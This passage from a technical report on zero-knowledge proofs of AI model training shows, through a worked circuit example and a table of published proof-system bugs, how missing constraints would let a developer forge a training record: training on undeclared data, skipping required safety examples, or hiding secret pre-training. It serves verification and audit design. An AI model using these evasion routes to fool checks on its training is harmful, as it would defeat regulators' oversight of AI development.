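Circuits have no decimals, so systems such as EZKL multiply each value by a fixed scale and round it to an integer. Here the scale is 10, so the weight is W = 23 and the target is Y = 60, while the input stays at 3. Multiplying by the learning rate means dividing by 10, so the prover supplies a quotient Q and a remainder R. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so −10 is stored as 91.

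| Constraint | Honest values |
|---|---|
| x and Y match the committed data for this step | 3 and 60 |
| Error: E = W·x − Y | 9 = 69 − 60 |
| Gradient: G = E·x | 27 = 9 × 3 |
| Division: G = 10Q + R | 27 = 20 + 7 |
| Q and R are both between 0 and 9 | 2 and 7 |
| Update: W′ = W − Q | 21 = 23 − 2 |
| The next step starts from W′ | 21 |

Rounding makes the new weight 2.1 rather than 2.03. If the next step used the same example, the update would be 0.09, which rounds to zero, so the weight would stay at 2.1 even though 2.0 fits the example perfectly. Real systems use a much finer scale, but the proof still describes training in the circuit's arithmetic, so a trainer who ran ordinary training and then tried to prove it would find that the weights differed slightly from the circuit's. Akgül and colleagues report that their proof-friendly approximations raised perplexity, a measure of prediction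 error, by 2 to 3 percent.

Each constraint rules out a false training history. The next table shows the constraints removed or weakened one at a time, each with a similar flaw that has been published and fixed.

| What the circuit fails to enforce | A false step it accepts | New weight | Similar published flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data match the commitment | The trainer uses y = 5 instead of 6 | 1.8 | Jolt, committed input |
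| x is the same in both places | x is 3 in the error and 0 in the gradient | 2.3 | RISC Zero, repeated register |
| R is less than 10 (the circuit checks R < G instead) | Q = 1, R = 17 | 2.2 | Polygon, division |
| Q is between 0 and 9 | Q = 33, R = 0, since 330 is 27 modulo 101 | −1.0 | Scroll, overflow |
| The next step starts from W′ | The next step starts from unrelated weights | Anything | Jolt, cut-off trace |

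The first row matters most for rules about training data. *Two bugs in Jolt* (Jo, 2026) describes a verifier that accepted a commitment to one value while the program ran on another. The same mistake in a proof of training would let a trainer commit to an approved dataset and train on a different one.

In the second row, the trainer can claim to have used an example that had no effect on the model, such as required safety data. RISC Zero's flaw was similar. As Cantina explains, when an instruction read the same register twice, the circuit didn't require the two values to be equal.

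The closest published case for the last row is also in Jolt, where zkSecurity found that the verifier could accept a truncated execution trace. A proof must show that the steps form one complete run, as well as that each step is correct.

Lookup tables add another risk. Plonky2's padding flaw could add an entry that maps 0 to 0. In a table for the exponential function, which should map 0 to 1, that entry would have let a prover claim that e⁰ is 0. Whether a cheating prover could benefit would depend on the rest of the circuit. The developers now pad tables by repeating an existing entry.

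### Audits of zero-knowledge machine-learning code

There appears to be no published AI audit of a proof-of-training system, and no one appears to have credited an AI auditor with finding a disclosed flaw in zero-knowledge machine-learning code. Some of the code isn't available to audit. Liang and colleagues could find no public implementation of Kaizen and had to use the performance figures in its paper, although the zkLoRA code is public.

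Human auditors have reviewed EZKL, a tool that proves a model's outputs rather than its training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) called it the most mature open-source library of its kind but not yet suitable for production. Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) lists an 11-week review, and Zkonduit, the company behind EZKL, says the audit covered version 21.0.0. Yet EZKL's *Security* page still says that the software "has not been audited". The page is probably out of date, but a user who read only one of these sources would be misled about either the audit or its scope.

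Several results from circuits and zkVMs plausibly apply to proofs of training. The quotient and remainder in the example are hints that the prover calculates and the circuit must check. zkao found a similar hint, a scaling factor, left unchecked in OpenVM's library. Both Liao and colleagues and Liang and colleagues use lookup arguments based on sums of fractions, the method involved in the stwo-cairo flaw that Axiom's auditor found. Rekt's *Default Settings* reports that lookup sums were among the values missing from the challenge hash in the six proof systems OtterSec examined. An AI auditor should therefore have a good chance of recognising when lookup sums are missing from the hash in a proof-of-training system that generates its own challenges by hashing.

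Proof systems for machine learning can also inherit flaws from the code they build on. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) extends Jolt's proof system to prove model outputs. zkSecurity described a flaw in Jolt where the verifier never compared a value claimed by the prover with the polynomial it was supposed to come from. The verifier accepted 1333338 as the output of a program that had returned 1333337. Anyone auditing Jolt Atlas would need to know which version of Jolt's code it uses, though this flaw doesn't show that Jolt Atlas was ever vulnerable.

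The detection rates from zkbugs don't apply to proofs of training. Those tests used Circom circuits, whereas the zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT provers are GPU programs, and a training circuit can be enormous. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses circuits of up to 25.3 million constraints for model outputs. An auditor can't usefully read that many constraints one by one. It would do better to read the code that generates them, because that code reuses a few templates hundreds of times, and a mistake in one template affects every layer that uses it.

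Xue and colleagues also show why a missing check is hard to judge from one place in the code. Their method could remove an average of a quarter of all constraints from circuits built with EZKL and a similar tool without weakening the circuits. Another part of a circuit often enforces the same limit as an absent range check, so an AI auditor that reported every absence would raise false alarms.

The opposite mistake, removing checks that are needed, is more dangerous. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and checks that both numbers are between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant on its own, because it follows from the other check and the equation. A developer who confirmed this for each check separately and then removed both would let x and y take any values that sum to 10. Xue and colleagues' method avoids this circular reasoning, but developers under pressure to reduce the computation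 needed for proving may cut checks less carefully. An AI audit after every such optimisation would be worthwhile.

The papers need checking as well as the code. Read literally, the definition of soundness in Liao and colleagues' paper allows a cheating prover to succeed with a probability just below 1. This is presumably a slip, since the paper's security analysis later requires the probability to be negligible. But an AI auditor that used the definition as the specification would check the code against the wrong rule.

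As with stwo-cairo, the most convincing audit result would be a forged proof. For a small model, anyone could confirm the forgery by repeating the training step and checking that the claimed weights are wrong.

### What the declared run leaves out

Even a perfect proof covers only the run that the trainer declares. Detecting undeclared runs, like detecting withheld workload certificates, depends on the hardware monitoring and inspections discussed earlier.

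An undeclared run can also feed into a declared one. The example started from a weight of 2.3, and the circuit didn't check where that number came from. A developer who is free to choose the starting weights can do most of the training in secret, then declare and prove only the last part. Akgül and colleagues address this for fine-tuning by starting from a public model. For training from scratch, the verifier could require random starting weights generated from a seed that the trainer can't choose. The training data could still contain answers written by a secret model, and checking the starting weights wouldn't reveal that.

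The end of the run needs a similar link, because the developer could continue training after the last proven step and deploy the result. The verifier would have to establish that the deployed model has the committed weights, for example with proofs that its outputs were computed with those weights. An AI auditor could point out that a protocol lacks these links, but it couldn't discover secret training by reading the protocol's code.

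### When the assumptions fail

Proof systems also depend on mathematical assumptions, and correct code cannot make up for a false one. In November 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart) disproved several conjectures that designers had used to justify the security and efficiency of widely used hash-based proof systems, including FRI, STIR and WHIR.

These systems encode data as points on a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier checks random positions to see whether the prover's table is close to a valid one. To save work, the prover combines many tables using random multipliers, and the verifier tests only the combination. This is safe if one bad table almost always makes the combination bad too, a property that *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) summarizes as "local agreement forces global correctness". A proximity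 gap guarantees this up to a certain distance, measured as the share of positions where a table differs from the nearest valid one.

A larger guaranteed distance means fewer checks are needed. If a bad combination is wrong in half of all positions, each check misses the problem half of the time, so a cheater has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of passing 100 checks. For an encoding that doubles the length of the data, designers could assume a distance of almost half under the conjecture. The established bound was about 29 percent, which requires 200 checks for the same security. With only 100 checks, that bound guarantees only that a cheater's chance is at most about 1 in 2⁵⁰.

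Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement* describes several results that appeared within days of the Ethereum Foundation's announcement of a prize for settling the conjecture, and zkSecurity counts three papers that disprove it. None of them appears to give a practical way to forge proofs in a deployed system. Designers can use more checks, which makes proofs larger, or rely on a weaker conjecture. An AI auditor can help by calculating how much security the code's settings provide under proven bounds and comparing that with the level stated in the documentation.

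The refutations don't affect zkLoRA or zkLLMPoT, whose commitments rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, while hash-based systems would probably remain secure. Switching systems changes which assumptions a verifier relies on but doesn't remove the need for them.

AI has started to test such assumptions directly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate in the selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The two larger versions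 remain impractical to attack, and the result doesn't extend to lattice cryptography in general, the family HAWK belongs to.

The model developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, and The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost at roughly $100,000. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme from NIST's process. Anthropic also announced a better attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) describes the two results as very different in quality, and neither affects any production system.

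HAWK's failure shows that an AI can find a serious weakness in a scheme that experts had studied for years, at a price many organisations could pay. The failure doesn't weaken any existing proof of training, because HAWK isn't a proof system. Similar searches aimed at the assumptions behind proof systems would be a valuable addition to code audits, especially if researchers also published failed attempts.

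A regulator can prepare for a broken cryptographic assumption by keeping dated copies of the proofs it accepts. A proof from well before the break is still decent evidence, unless the trainer already knew of the weakness. The regulator could also require trainers to keep the committed weights and data, so that they can prove the same run again with a different proof system.
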